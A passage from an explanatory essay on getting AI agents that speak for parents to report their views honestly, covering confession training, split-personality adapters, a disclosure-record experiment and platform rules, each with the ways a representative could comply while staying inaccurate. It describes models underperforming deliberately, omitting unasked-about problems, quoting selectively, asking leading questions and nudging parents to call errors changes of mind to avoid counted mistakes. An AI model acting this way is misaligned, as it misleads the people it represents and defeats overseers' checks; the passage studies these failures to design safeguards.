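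Their follow-up compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had failed instead of saying it was unsure. The change could reflect thoroughness as much as honesty. Results appeared to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, mostly because the model admitted to wrong answers but didn't say why it had given them. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer developers' questions honestly but leave out problems they didn't think to ask about.

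A confession from the parent's representative might list which claims came from the parent, which ones the representative guessed, and what it left out. The developer would train a judge to check this list against the interview transcript. The developer must also keep the parent's reaction to the confession out of the representative's reward. If parents rejected drafts with long confessions, and those rejections lowered the reward, the representative would learn to confess less.

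*Confessions* trains the model to confess using the same weights that produce its answers, so training either one could still affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reporter can't change that answer.

Without training, a form for disclosures may achieve little. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave the model gpt-5.6-sol 100 work logs in which a search had never returned its results. A user then asked a question that only those results could answer. Rocchia told the model to answer and fill in a record with a section for anything unresolved. The model mentioned the missing results in 29 of these records, compared with 5 when it filled in a shorter record without that section.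 In 71 cases it declared that nothing was unresolved.

A second run gave similar results, and Rocchia compared its records with the answers. All 30 records that disclosed the gap came with answers that also mentioned it, and in the 70 cases where the answer left the gap out, the record did too. Yet when Rocchia had asked directly whether any search lacked results, the model answered yes for every log. A blank labeled "anything unresolved" therefore seems a poor substitute for a specific question, such as "Did the parent say this, or did you infer it?"

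Confessions also depend on whether the representative can recognise its own errors. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion. A representative whose notes wrongly record that the parent supports a ban can honestly say it has nothing to confess. And because a confession leaves the reward for the statement unchanged, a representative could keep writing vague statements and admit to each one, so someone has to read the confessions and act on them.

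### Rules for statements and corrections

The platform can also restrict what a representative submits, regardless of what the representative has learned. The rules below would make inaccurate statements easier to spot, but a representative could get around each of them.

| Rule | Cost | Who must run it | How a representative could comply without being accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the decision that the statement implies | The committee has to publish its options early | The committee and the platform | Name whichever decision most parents would approve |
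| Link each claim to the principal's own words | The platform stores private interviews | The platform, with an auditor who checks links | Quote selectively, or ask leading questions to obtain a quotation |
| Allow "I do not know your view" | Committees receive fewer statements | The developer, who sets the reward | Use it for every awkward question |
| Separate "my agent got this wrong" from "I changed my mind" | Users answer another question when they make a correction | The platform | Encourage users to say that they changed their minds |

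Under the first rule, the parent would see the label "This statement counts against the full ban and for the Senate's version" beside the draft. The draft "Any new rules should strike a sensible balance" would need the label "This statement doesn't favour any of the options", so the parent could easily see that it takes no position. The platform should have an independent reader write the label, because a representative can attach a clear label to its own unclear sentence. A draft for an undecided parent also needs a label, such as "torn between the full ban and the Senate's version".

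Links to the parent's words help with the opposite problem, in which the draft clearly states something the parent never said. Each link should show the question as well as the answer, because "Yes, something has to be done" means something different after "Are you worried about these apps?" than after "Should the state ban them?" If the representative inferred a claim, the draft should mark it as a guess. Parents may then pay more attention to the marked claims and less to the linked ones, so the platform should sometimes test whether they notice an error in a linked claim.

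"I do not know your view" is useful only if the reward makes it neither a refuge nor a punishment. The Brier score offers a way to do this. When the representative abstains, the developer can score it as if it had forecast the result of an opinion poll, *m*. If its real belief is *q*, speaking honestly earns more than abstaining by

[(*m* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)] − *q*(1 − *q*) = (*m* − *q*)².

This is never negative, and it grows with the difference between the parent and the average person. If 70% of parents oppose the ban and the representative is 90% sure that this parent supports it, then *q* is 0.1 and speaking gains 0.36. If the representative has no information beyond the poll, it gains nothing by speaking and can admit that it has none. Habermolt's agents already stay out of debates when they judge their memory insufficient, but only the agent makes that judgement. This rule would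 test the judgement against a blind answer.

Asking users which kind of correction they are making, as Low and colleagues suggest, helps only if the platform handles the two answers differently. If the parent chooses "my agent got this wrong", the platform should correct the note, count an error and look for other statements based on the same note. If the parent chooses "I changed my mind", it should add a dated entry and leave the old statement on record as accurate for its time. Some corrections fit neither answer, because the parent may only want simpler wording or may not remember what they used to think.

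If a developer counts errors, the representative has an incentive to get parents to say they changed their minds. It could introduce each correction with "Has your thinking moved on?", and a parent might agree out of politeness. Parents can also really believe they changed their minds when they didn't, since people in the choice-blindness experiments often took altered answers for their own. The platform should therefore word the question itself and compare the reply with what the parent said before seeing any draft. If the parent reports a change of mind but their earlier answer already matches the correction, the representative got it wrong.
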